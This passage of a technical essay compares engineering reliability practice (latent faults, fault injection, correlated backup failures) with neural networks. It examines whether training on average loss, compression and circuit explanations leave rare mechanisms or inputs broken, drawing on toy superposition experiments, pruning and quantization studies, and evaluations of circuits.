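A latent fault is a defect that goes unnoticed because the conditions that expose it have not occurred. The Pentium's table had latent faults from the day Intel made it. *Software Triggers as a Function of Time* (Chillarege and Bassin, 1995) calls these conditions triggers. Chillarege and Bassin studied faults in a large operating system for two years after its release and found that the mix of triggers changed over time. We may therefore learn little from a good first year about faults that need the second year's triggers.

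Latent faults are especially dangerous in safety equipment. A seized backup pump does no harm until the main pump fails, and by then it is too late to repair it. Engineers therefore test dormant parts on a schedule. If a part breaks at an average rate r, and engineers test it at intervals of length T and repair it if it is broken, it will be broken about r × T / 2 of the time, because breakdowns happen on average halfway between tests. A pump that breaks on average once in ten years will be out of order about 5% of the time with yearly tests and 0.4% with monthly ones. If nobody ever tests it, it has a 63% chance of being broken after ten years.

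Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis to decide what needs testing. They list every part of a system and every way it can fail. A valve, for instance, can stick open or stick closed. For each failure, they record its effect on the rest of the system, its severity, its likelihood and how anyone would notice it. Recording severity separately from likelihood keeps rare but deadly failures on the list, and asking how anyone would notice a failure draws attention to latent faults.

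The analysis predicts how a system will respond to a failure, and fault injection tests the prediction. Engineers break something, for example by corrupting a value in memory, and check whether the alarm sounds and the backup takes over. Ablation is much the same operation, but interpretability researchers usually ablate a component to learn what it does, while an engineer who injects a fault already knows that and wants to learn whether the rest of the system can handle the failure.

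Scheduled tests suit parts that wear out. Software does not wear out, as Butler and Finelli point out, and its faults are there from the start. Repeating an identical test on an unchanged program with no randomness adds nothing, but repeating tests after every change is useful. When Bentley's team reran their old proofs on the next version of the Pentium 4, they found another complex arithmetic bug. A neural network's parameters do not wear out either, but developers often train a released model further, which could break a rare mechanism without visibly affecting the average.

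### Backups that fail together

Two imperfect systems could in principle make one very reliable system. If each fails on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on one in a million. In software, this means having separate teams write the same program and comparing the programs' outputs.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification, without cooperating. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs. Most versions failed very rarely, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

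This can happen without copying, because some inputs are difficult for everyone. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each version has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input, and that no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. Two versions both fail on 10% × 10% = 1% of the hard inputs, or one in 10,000 of all inputs. That is 100 times the rate that independence predicts. More generally, if h is the chance that a version fails on a given input, the rate of joint failure is the average of h², which exceeds the square of the average h whenever some inputs are harder than others.

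Butler and Finelli add that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent when failure rates are very low. Joint failures would be so rare that measuring them would take as long as testing the combined system.

Different language models also fail on some of the same inputs, such as one version of a spatial question that most models got wrong in Kelly and colleagues' exam. So a developer who uses one model to check another can't multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will fail.

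Hardware can also fail selectively. *Cores that don't count* (2021), by Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google, describes processor cores, the units of a chip that run programs, that silently get certain calculations wrong. Google found a few such cores per several thousand machines. A faulty core may do almost everything correctly and fail only on a particular operation, sometimes only with certain data or at certain temperatures.

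One processor core encrypted data incorrectly, but decrypting the data on the same core exactly reversed the error. A check that encrypted and decrypted a message on that core would always pass, but decrypting the message on any other core would produce gibberish. Engineers can catch such faults by repeating a calculation on a different core, though this doubles the work. Similarly, a model asked to check its own answers may miss a mistake if the check relies on the mechanism that caused it.

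### How far the comparison holds

Engineers can rely on a great deal of design knowledge that nobody has for a neural network. The Pentium's designers decided what its table was for, which circuits would read it, and what each entry had to be. A learned mechanism has no specification, so after training, researchers have to infer its purpose, its boundaries, and what it should pass on to the rest of the network.

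Failure mode analysis is the first method affected, because it starts from a full list of parts. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary lacks features for some London boroughs, so an analyst working from it would leave those features out and couldn't tell from the dictionary that they were missing. Bushnaq and colleagues' parts cover more of their model, but that model is much smaller and the parts reproduce it only roughly.

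Bryant's method has even stricter requirements. It worked because two short conditions describe everything one division step must do and guarantee that the next step receives an input it can handle. Nobody can yet write comparable conditions for the part of a language model that completes "John gave a drink to". Intel's three escaped bugs show that specifications are hard to get right even when engineers design the parts themselves.

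Repairs are also riskier in a neural network. Intel could rewrite every unused entry in its table without affecting multiplication, but changing one feature in a network with superposition may disturb others. Even in the vocabulary, where the entries look separate, Tang and colleagues' cruder repair broke some healthy tokens.

Still, the vocabulary is the part of a language model most like the Pentium's table, because it has a full list of entries and a simple test for each. The faults are similar too, since the bad entries in both tables never received proper values. These similarities probably explain why component testing has had its clearest successes with tokens. Engineering methods should also work on the ordinary software around a model, such as filters and monitors, which does have specifications. For example, a developer can inject a fault by feeding a monitor a known bad answer,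 then check that it raises the alarm.

Other lessons don't require a specification. The limits that Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, describe apply to anything tested from the outside. The Pentium shows that a fault's failure rate depends on the inputs, so a developer who quotes a failure rate for a language model should say which inputs it assumes. Given Knight and Leveson's result, anyone who claims that two models fail independently should provide evidence for it. Intel's repair suggests providing a safe response for cases that are supposed never to occur, such as passing them to a person, although a developer first has to recognise those cases.

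Testing components one at a time can also miss failures. Butler and Finelli argue that knowing a system's internal structure does not remove the need for impractical amounts of testing, because someone still has to justify any claim about how the failures of its parts combine. Engineers try to keep parts separate so that they can reason about these combinations. A tester who checked the two features in Shi and colleagues' smallest network one at a time would pass both and miss the failure that occurs when they appear together.

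## Does optimising average error leave rare mechanisms broken?

Those who trust the average and those who want to test every component disagree first about whether training on average loss improves rare mechanisms along with common ones. If it does, a good average needs little extra checking, but if training perfects some mechanisms and leaves others broken, the average can hide the resulting faults. The clearest evidence comes from networks so small that researchers know every function the network should compute.

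### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, built one such network to test a method for splitting a model's parameters into mechanisms. It has 100 inputs. Most are zero at any given time, and the rest lie between −1 and 1. For each input x, the network should output x + ReLU(x). A residual connection carries the inputs past the neurons to the output, so the neurons only have to supply the ReLU part. The network has 50 neurons, each computing one ReLU, for 100 functions.

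The obvious solution is to give 50 functions a neuron each and ignore the other 50. An ignored function is wrong only when its input is positive, and its squared error then averages 1/3. Active inputs are positive half the time, so an ignored function's error averages 1/6 when its input is active, and the average over all 100 functions is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network had a lower error, about 0.06 according to an online write-up of later work by Jai, Sara and colleagues, and was no more accurate on some functions than on others. It seemed to be computing 100 functions with 50 neurons, which researchers call computation in superposition. Braun and colleagues were wary of that term because they suspected their network depended less on having few active inputs than the theory required.

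*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026), the formal version of the later work, traced the gain to the shortcut. The original network represents its 100 inputs as random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. These directions are only nearly perpendicular, so the shortcut returns each input plus a little of the other 99. The neurons therefore have to produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a matrix of corrections for this mixing.

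Bhagat and colleagues then varied M. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution. As the entries of M grew to a typical size of about 0.03, the loss fell steadily. When they took a network trained with leaks and continued training it without them, its loss went straight back to that of the obvious solution. So the leaks did not merely help training find a solution that would also work without them.

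The extra job surprisingly improves the score, and nobody has fully explained why. The neurons' weights mostly lie in the 50 directions that M emphasises most. Weights built by hand from M alone also beat the obvious solution, though by less than the trained network did. Shi and colleagues point out that the loss curves come from single training runs, but the test with M set to zero is still hard to reconcile with the original interpretation.

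### What changes when large errors cost more

A reader of the online write-up suggested that a network might need a loss that penalises large errors more heavily in order to compute in superposition. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this idea. They removed the shortcut, so that the target was ReLU(x), and made each input active 2% of the time. They trained networks on losses that raise each error to a power before averaging, and tried various powers.

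A function's conditional error is its squared error on inputs where it should produce a positive output. If the network ignores the function, this error is 1/3. Training with squared error left half of the functions with almost no conditional error and the other half with close to 1/3. Training with any of the larger exponents tested (2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8) gave all 100 functions nearly the same conditional error, far below 1/3.

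The comparison between networks used the standard deviation of the 100 errors divided by their mean. This ratio is 1 if half the functions have no error and the other half all have the same error. The network trained on squared error scored 0.999. The networks trained with larger exponents scored between 0.028 and 0.046, so a typical function's error was within a few per cent of the average. Across ten random seeds, the ratio varied by at most 0.003. A version ten times as large, with 1,000 functions and 500 neurons, scored 0.06 when trained on fourth-power error.

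The fourth-power network gives each function its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves ten to twelve functions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked this by moving the activity that one function produced onto another function's neurons. In every pair they tried, the second function's output became the network's largest.

### Why squared error permits dead functions

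A simplified case shows why 2 is the dividing line. Suppose exactly one of the 100 functions is active at a time, each equally often. The active function should output 1 and the others 0. The total error is the sum of the errors over all 100 outputs.

If the network drops 50 functions, half the time it outputs 0 where it should output 1. The expected squared error is 0.5 × 1² = 0.5.

Suppose instead that the functions share neurons in pairs. An active neuron then indicates that one of two functions is active, but not which, so the network outputs 0.5 for both. One output is 0.5 too low and the other 0.5 too high, so the squared error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, the same as before.

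Raising the errors to the fourth power makes the loss from sharing lower than the loss from dropping functions. Dropping still gives a loss of 0.5 × 1⁴ = 0.5, but sharing gives 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁴ = 0.125. For a general exponent q, dropping gives 0.5 and sharing gives 2 × 0.5^q, so sharing has a lower loss when q is above 2 and a higher loss when q is below 2. Training found a better way to share than pairing, using larger combinations of neurons. Dropping half the functions had about 28 times the fourth-power loss of that solution.

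Since the simplified case ends in a tie, something it leaves out, such as negative inputs or several functions being active together, must have led the network trained on squared error to drop functions. In a 2026 LessWrong post, two researchers who sign as Linda and Phil describe how small such a factor can be. Linda had been training a small network to hold more circuits than it had neurons, and expected noise in the inputs to lead to a compromise between sharing and reliability. Instead, the network ended up using almost as few neurons per circuit as it could.

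Linda and Phil argue that squared error is generally the same whether or not functions share neurons. They calculated that dropping functions gives the same loss as grouping them on shared neurons. They then checked the best shared arrangement for three functions on two neurons (the corners of a triangle) and for four on three (the corners of a tetrahedron). The losses were 1/3 and 1/4, the same as from dropping one function in each case.

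They acknowledge gaps in their proof. They assumed that random directions are a good way to share neurons, and they extrapolated from two small cases. They also have no exact result for inputs with several active functions, where they expect some arrangements to be better than others.

When one function is active at a time, a standard bound that Shi and colleagues review closes the gap. Write the network's answers as a table M with one column for each function that could be active. The perfect table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With T functions and D neurons, every answer passes through D numbers, so M has rank at most D, and the squared differences from the perfect table add up to at least T − D. Any arrangement that makes full use of the neurons reaches this minimum if its readout is the best possible. The expected loss is therefore

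1 − D/T

whether the network drops functions, pairs them or spreads them out. For 50 neurons and 100 functions, it is 0.5. The bound assumes a linear readout. Shi and colleagues note that small networks with a ReLU after the readout do learn to share dimensions under squared error, because the ReLU can remove some of the interference.

### Even error is not the same as working functions

The fourth-power network computes no function exactly. Its outputs average about 81% of their targets, because shrinking every answer also shrinks the interference that active functions cause in idle outputs. If a function counts as working only when its answer is within 10% of the target, the network trained on squared error has about 50 working functions and the fourth-power network probably has none. Someone who could find out which 50 functions worked might well prefer the network trained on squared error.

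The fourth-power network also looks worse on average squared error. For a table of rank 50, the sum of squared entries is at least the square of the diagonal sum divided by 50. If each diagonal entry averages 0.81, the diagonal sum is 81 and the total squared difference from the perfect table is at least

81²/50 − 2 × 81 + 100 ≈ 69

which is 0.69 per input, against 0.5 for the network that drops half its functions. So a developer who compared the two on average squared error, with one function active at a time, would choose the network in which 50 functions never work.

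In these experiments, the average shows that something is wrong, since 0.5 is half the loss of a network that does nothing. But it doesn't show whether 50 functions are dead or 100 are mediocre.

### Which function the network gives up

The 100 functions were all equally common, so these experiments do not show that rare functions are learned less well, but the same arithmetic suggests that they would be. Suppose only one neuron is available for two functions with frequencies f and g, where f ≥ g. Using the neuron for the first function and dropping the second gives a squared error of g. If the functions share the neuron, the best outputs are f/(f + g) for the first and g/(f + g) for the second, and the total error is 2fg/(f + g). This equals g when the functions are equally common and is larger otherwise. For example, if the first is nine times as common as the second, sharing gives an error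 of 1.8g. So under squared error with a linear readout, when one function is rarer, dropping it gives a lower error than sharing the neuron.

Fourth-power error protects rare functions better, but only up to a point. In the nine-to-one case, sharing costs about 0.62g, so it is worthwhile, though the neuron's answer for the rare function is only about a third of full strength. Once the common function is about 57 times as frequent as the rare one, dropping the rare one is cheaper even under fourth-power error. (A network could avoid this by pairing rare functions with one another.)

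A feature's importance, like its frequency, affects how a network represents it. Shi and colleagues describe a simplified model in which the most important features each get their own dimension, the least important get none, and those in between can share dimensions if they are rarely active. The quantization model of scaling similarly assumes that a network learns the most useful skills and lacks the rest.

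### What pruned image classifiers forget

Compression similarly limits the capacity of real models. Pruning sets many of a network's weights to zero, and quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Developers often accept the compressed model if its average accuracy has barely changed.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) measured how pruning affected individual classes and images as well as overall accuracy. For each level of pruning, they trained 30 networks to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy did, and the images for which the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differed from the most common answer among 30 unpruned ones.

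| Version | Average accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change | Images with a different usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

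The smallest numbers in this table mean little. Hooker and colleagues tested each class at the 5% level, which would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance. Storing the weights with 16 bits hardly affects a network, yet it changed the usual answer on more images than pruning (removing) 30% of the weights did. Perhaps 2,000 of the changed images have no stable answer. But chance cannot explain the 372 affected classes at 70% pruning, where average accuracy dropped by only 1.7 points. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the typical loss was far larger than the typical gain.

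The forgotten images were also unusually hard. Even the uncompressed network classified only 39.8% of a sample of them correctly. When 85 people examined forgotten and ordinary images, they judged that 20% of the forgotten ones had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. More of the forgotten images also showed several objects (59% against 40%) or required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab (44% against 9%). Some of the images that pruning "forgets" therefore had no clearly correct label to begin with. In a collection of faces, however, Hooker and colleagues found that images with rare attributes were overrepresented among the forgotten ones, and they suggest that large networks use much of their capacity on unusual cases.

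### Rare words and small languages after quantization

Quantized language models give a more direct test of rarity. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) asked 27 downloadable models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters to define 429 rare English words, and separately to use each word in sentences. They repeated this at several levels of quantization, down to about 2.6 bits per weight.

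At the lowest level, some small models became unusable. In the other models below 2 billion parameters, the number of correct definitions fell by 20% to 67%, though the models usually still used the words fluently. One model had correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. After quantization, it said that "dirge" was not a recognised English word, yet wrote a sentence about taking a dirge through Europe. The loss was greater for rare words than for common words in all eight small models that could be compared, and significantly greater in six. Among the rare words, the loss was greatest for the rarest in six of seven models.

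Perplexity, the usual average metric, is the exponential of the average log loss per token. It rose by 44.7% in one model and 47.6% in another, which correspond to increases in average log loss of 0.37 and 0.39 nats per token. But the first model lost only 3.6% of its definitions, while the second lost 43.6%. Perplexity alone would have made the two look almost equally damaged.

Most models above about 3 billion parameters kept their definitions even at the lowest level, and a common 4-bit format did not clearly harm any model with at least 1 billion. Rarity also does not always predict what a model will lose. Singh and colleagues also cite a study by Wu and colleagues of three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, in which compression harmed answers about popular people and things more than answers about obscure ones.

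Results across languages are just as mixed. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) reports that translation into or from Japanese and French stayed close to full quality, while Zulu and several Indian languages started lower and lost the most. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) found that when models had to retrieve information from long documents, accuracy fell up to five times as much in other languages as in English. But *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no extra harm to other languages from a method that uses English text to decide which weights to store more precisely.

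The measured drop in performance can depend more on the test than on the language. Singh and colleagues cite work by Marchisio and colleagues in which automatic benchmarks in Japanese showed an average drop of 1.7%, while people who judged answers to realistic prompts reported a drop of 16%. In another study they cite, quantization changed up to 21% of a model's answers from biased to unbiased or the reverse, but the overall bias score stayed the same.

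### Removing experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of small sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The developer can easily measure an expert's activation frequency by counting how often the router picks it. Removing experts saves memory, because all of them must be kept in memory even though each token uses only a few (*When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far*, 2026).

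The effect of removing experts depends heavily on which ones are removed. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing three particular experts from the model Qwen3-30B-A3B raised its perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86, and that the model began to repeat itself and could no longer reason. Removing three other experts raised perplexity only to 8.71.

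The second result looks harmless, but we can't tell from the average alone. A rise from 8.70 to 8.71 is about 0.001 nats per token. The same rise would occur if one token in 10,000 became about 100,000 times less probable and the rest did not change. Distinguishing a harmless change from severe damage to a few tokens would require testing the model on text for which the router used to pick those three experts.

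Results differ just as widely between methods for choosing which experts to remove. In *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far*, removing two of the eight experts in each layer of Mixtral keeps 98% of the model's average accuracy with one method and 63% with another. The second method was designed to preserve accuracy fairly across subject areas in models whose routers spread tokens more widely than Mixtral's. According to *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026), the choice of experts can also depend on the sample of text used to measure their importance. For example, an expert that handles legal Dutch would look useless if the sample were English news.

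Whole experts may also be the wrong unit to remove. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) locates specialised knowledge in particular neurons within and across experts, and removes neurons rather than whole experts. With 90% of the neurons kept, six models retained 95% to 104% of their original performance on average. With half kept, they retained 44% to 88%. An average above 100% can still hide serious losses on some tasks, because gains on others can cancel them.

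The table below sets average and narrow scores side by side for the cases where both are known.

| Change | Average score | Narrow score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of an image classifier's weights removed | Accuracy down 1.7 points | 372 of 1,000 classes changed significantly |
| One small language model cut to about 2.6 bits per weight | Perplexity up 47.6% | 43.6% of rare-word definitions lost |
| Another model cut to the same level | Perplexity up 44.7% | 3.6% of rare-word definitions lost |
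| A multilingual model compressed, tested in Japanese | Benchmarks down 1.7% | Human ratings on realistic prompts down 16% |
| Language models quantized, tested for bias | No change in the overall score | Up to 21% of answers switched |

### From small networks to language models

These compression studies suggest that models store some rare knowledge less robustly, and that a developer who checks only average metrics after compression can miss that this knowledge is gone. None of them shows that training left anything broken. The model that lost the meaning of "dirge" in quantization had learned it in training, so training on average loss was enough to teach it a rare word.

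The 100-function result is evidence about training, but language models train on log loss, which makes a large difference. Suppose the network with 50 neurons and 100 equally common functions must now give a probability to each of the 100 possible answers. If it drops 50 functions, no neuron responds when one of those 50 is active, so it gives each of them a probability of 1/50. The loss is then ln 50, or 3.9 nats, half the time, for an average of 1.96 nats. If the functions share neurons in pairs, the right answer always gets a probability of 1/2 and the loss is 0.69 nats, so dropping functions now gives almost three times the loss of sharing neurons.

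The network can do better still by giving each function its own direction in a plane and scoring each answer by how closely its direction matches the active one. The right answer then always scores highest, and multiplying all the scores by a large enough number pushes its probability as close to 1 as desired. In principle, two neurons are enough for all 100 functions, though the weights would have to be huge and a little noise would ruin the result.

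Small experiments partly support this. Linda and Phil trained networks to squeeze three to five features into two dimensions under four losses. With squared error, the arrangements followed no pattern, and some features lay almost on top of each other. With the log loss that language models use, in which the outputs share a fixed total probability, the features shared the two dimensions most clearly. With a second kind of log loss, which scores each output separately as a yes-or-no question, the networks spread out three features, but when given four or five they stored two and dropped the rest. Using a log loss therefore doesn't by itself prevent features from being dropped. A mechanism deep inside a language model affects the output probabilities only through later layers, and nobody knows which of these small cases it most resembles.

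Some evidence suggests that large models store features in overlapping directions. Liu, Liu and Gore found that the output layers of four model families behaved as if they stored all their tokens this way. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) mentions work by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reporting that large language models correct errors in individual features, which a model would need to do if its features interfered with one another.

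The best opposing evidence is the under-trained tokens, which are broken in models trained on log loss. But these tokens failed because they hardly appeared in the training text, not because other mechanisms took their place. A mechanism with almost no examples would probably fail under any loss, including one that punished large errors heavily. The small networks, by contrast, dropped functions even though they had as many examples as they could use.

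The experiments with 50 neurons show that training on an average can leave half of a network's mechanisms dead even when a better-balanced solution exists. They give little reason to expect the same split in a language model. A language model more likely has many rare mechanisms that work weakly and some that never formed for lack of examples, but this is a guess based on indirect evidence.

### An experiment that would settle it

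Researchers could test this by training language models on text that includes tasks requiring rarely used mechanisms. They would invent, say, 1,000 small tasks of equal difficulty, such as replacing a word with the one three places earlier, and give each task its own made-up keyword. They would add examples of these tasks to ordinary text at frequencies from one in a thousand tokens to one in ten million, train models of several sizes, and then measure the conditional error on each task with new examples.

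The design has to separate rarity from a shortage of examples. A task that takes up one token in 100,000 appears 10,000 times in a billion tokens, and so does a task that takes up one in a million in a run of 10 billion tokens. If the model learns both equally well, only the number of examples matters, and more text will fix rare mechanisms. If it learns the second task less well, the rarer task is losing out to everything else the model has to learn. (The longer run also gives the model more time to forget, so the researchers would need to spread the examples evenly.)

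They would then repeat the training with a loss that gives more weight to the worst errors, such as the tilted loss that Muhamed and colleagues used for sparse autoencoders. If the 100-function result carries over, ordinary training in the smaller models should produce two distinct groups of tasks, those the model performs almost perfectly and those it does not learn, which should be mostly rare. The tilted loss should merge the two groups, probably while increasing the average error. If ordinary log loss already produces a smooth spread of errors, and the tilted loss barely changes it, then the dead functions are specific to squared error.

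## Do explanations that fit on average hold on every input?

To test a model one component at a time, testers need a correct explanation of what the components are and when the model uses them. Researchers usually check such an explanation by removing every part of the model that it leaves out and measuring how much the output changes on average. An explanation could pass this check and still be wrong on the rare inputs where testers most need it.

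### Three circuits and their worst inputs

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso examined the inputs on which three published circuits perform worst. The indirect-object circuit is supposed to explain how GPT-2 small names the recipient in sentences like those in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit. The greater-than circuit in the same model completes a phrase such as "from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The docstring circuit in a small four-layer model predicts the next argument name in the description of a Python function.

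They ran the model on a second text of the same kind and fed the resulting values into every connection outside the circuit. If the circuit is complete, the content of the second text shouldn't matter. They then calculated the KL divergence between the full model's predicted probabilities and the circuit's. When the model is almost certain of one word, the divergence is about −ln q, where q is the circuit's probability for that word. A divergence of 0.7 then means q is about 50%, and a divergence of 5 means q is less than 1%.

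For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 texts with each text in a second set of 1,000, which makes a million pairs. They also ran a milder test on a million pairs in which the two texts were more alike. In the indirect-object task, for example, both sentences in a pair had the same place and object.

| Circuit | Second text | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
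| Indirect object | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Indirect object | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

With matched pairs, the indirect-object circuit looks decent on average. In its worst case, it gives a probability of about 1 in 7,000 to a word that the model predicts with near certainty. Many of the inputs that cause these failures look harmless to a reader. In one, Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model correctly predicts Stephen as the recipient, but the circuit predicts Jacob with high confidence.

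A kiss, a necklace or a ring, three of the eight objects in the data, appears in six of the ten worst unmatched pairs and eight of the ten worst matched ones. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are dormant in ordinary sentences and become active in romantic ones. This is a guess, and it doesn't obviously explain the other pairs in both lists, which all involve a basketball. But the object clearly matters, which contradicts the standard explanation of this circuit.

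The greater-than circuit held up better. In its ten worst unmatched pairs, its most likely answer was always the same as the model's. These pairs are also easy to explain, because the first text has a year ending in 94, which leaves only five possible years, while the second has a year ending in 01, which allows nearly all of them.

The figures for unmatched pairs may be unreliable. In two of the ten worst indirect-object pairs, the circuit and the model rank the same name first, and the published scores imply a divergence of roughly 1, but the reported value is over 13. The published answers for the matched pairs are consistent with their reported divergences, so the milder test, which uses matched pairs, is better evidence.

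### Circuits that are right when the model is wrong

An explanation of a model should also explain its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-2 small choose between the two names in 100,000 indirect-object sentences, and it chose wrongly in 884. The original hand-built circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Overall agreement was about 98.8%, which hides this gap almost completely. A tester who studied the circuit instead of the model would miss about 85% of the model's mistakes, because the circuit chooses the right name in those sentences.

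Three circuits found by automatic methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors under the same kind of ablation. The rarity of errors only partly explains this. For one model answering science questions, 38% of the examples used to find the circuit were errors, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced only 54.4% of the wrong choices, compared with 80.3% of the correct ones. Errors are also often close calls, which a small disturbance can reverse. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with equally close correct answers, some of the gaps in reproduction rates shrank for science questions, but the gaps for the indirect-object circuits remained.

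Adding attention heads back to the hand-built circuit at particular positions in the text let it reproduce most of the model's errors that it had missed. Attention heads are the units that move information between positions. On 26,000 new sentences, 63 additions raised the circuit's agreement with the model on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 points. Random additions of the same kind typically raised agreement on errors to 29%.

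The object mattered here too. The larger circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed. When the researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object with what they would have read from "snack", 107 of these errors disappeared. This supports the suspicion that parts outside the original circuit respond to particular objects. It also fits Moghadasi and Ghaderi's finding that GPT-2 small nearly always failed when the object was "the keys".

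Completing a circuit can require many more connections. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that, in a normally trained model, a circuit for the indirect-object task needed 4,000 connections to score 90% on a measure of agreement with the model and 16,000 to score 95%.

### A stand-in that memorises an example

Even if an explanation agrees perfectly with the model on the tested inputs, it may not work the way the model does. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit can compute a very different function that happens to give the same output as the model at the tested input.

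Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small example with a transcoder, which is a sparse stand-in for one layer of a network. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses few features at a time, but it predicts the layer's output from the layer's input. The layer in the example replaces every number in a list with its absolute value, which takes two ReLUs per number:

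|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

In each input, some numbers are zero and the rest lie between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs learned exactly these features. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur in 5% of the training examples. This time the transcoder learned an extra feature that responds to p and produces the whole output for it, even though the original layer treats p like any other input.

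The extra feature is useful to the transcoder because training penalises active features, and it handles p alone instead of using the normal three. The same penalty causes feature absorption. Olah found that such features need both a repeated input and a sparsity penalty, and that whether they form depends on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

A simplified version without negative numbers shows which inputs the stand-in gets wrong. Let the extra feature be ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which equals 1 on p and 0 whenever at least one of the three numbers is zero. The normal feature for x₁ must now equal 0 on p, so it becomes ReLU(x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2), and the features for x₂ and x₃ change in the same way. These still work when only one of the three numbers is nonzero. But for the input (1, 1, 0, 0, …), the stand-in returns (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, …). If each number is nonzero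 1% of the time, two of the first three are nonzero together on about 0.03% of ordinary inputs, so the average error stays low.

Olah's proposed fix is to compare derivatives as well as outputs. In the original layer, a small change to x₂ affects only the second output. The extra feature responds to the sum of three numbers, so a change to x₂ affects all three outputs. Olah added a penalty on the difference between the two layers' Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output changes with each input. Comparing whole tables is expensive, so the penalty compares their effects on random directions v:

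average of ‖J_original v − J_transcoder v‖²

This basically removed the extra feature, though the normal features for those three inputs remained slightly distorted.

Training a transcoder to match a layer's derivatives has limits. The transcoder can lower the penalty without becoming more faithful by adding barely active features with large weights, which supply the right derivatives with little loss of sparsity. Matching a real layer's derivatives perfectly may also be a mistake, because superposition adds small derivatives that are only interference. And the penalty is an average over training inputs, so a mismatch on a rare input adds little to it. Olah calls the work very preliminary, and notes that a transcoder has to match the model after every layer, which limits how far its method can drift from the model's.

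### Splitting the parameters themselves

Bushnaq and colleagues' split of a 67-million-parameter language model into about 10,000 live pieces, with 205 in use at each position, comes from a method designed to rule out this kind of cheating. Adversarial parameter decomposition splits up the model's own parameters instead of training a stand-in, as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a small remainder. A rank-one piece measures how strongly the activations point in one direction, and writes a proportional amount of another direction.
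2. Train a second network to read the model's activations and predict how important each piece is at each position, from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply each piece by a number between its predicted importance and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays fully on, while a piece with importance 0 can be on, off or anything in between.
4. Run the altered model and measure the KL divergence of its output from the original's. Do this once with random multipliers, and once with multipliers from an adversarial search, which adjusts them step by step to make the divergence as large as possible.
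5. Adjust the pieces and the predictor to reduce both divergences. At the same time, penalise high importance, pieces that are important too often, and a large remainder.

The method had two predecessors. In the first, which Braun and colleagues tested on their network with 100 functions, each component took up as much memory as the whole network, and researchers had to guess in advance how many components an input would use. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced the rank-one pieces and the random multipliers, and recovered the known mechanisms of several small networks. But random multipliers can easily miss the most harmful combinations, so the third version added the search.

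Requiring that any combination of unimportant pieces be removable prevents memorisation. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a method that creates one piece for every training text, each of which reproduces the model's output on that text alone. If only the matching piece were on for each text, the method would score perfectly, but its pieces would reveal nothing about the model. If the other pieces could also be on, they would spoil the output. In practice, the actual method did not use more pieces when the researchers allowed it up to four times as many.

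The decomposition withstands a short search but not a long one:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
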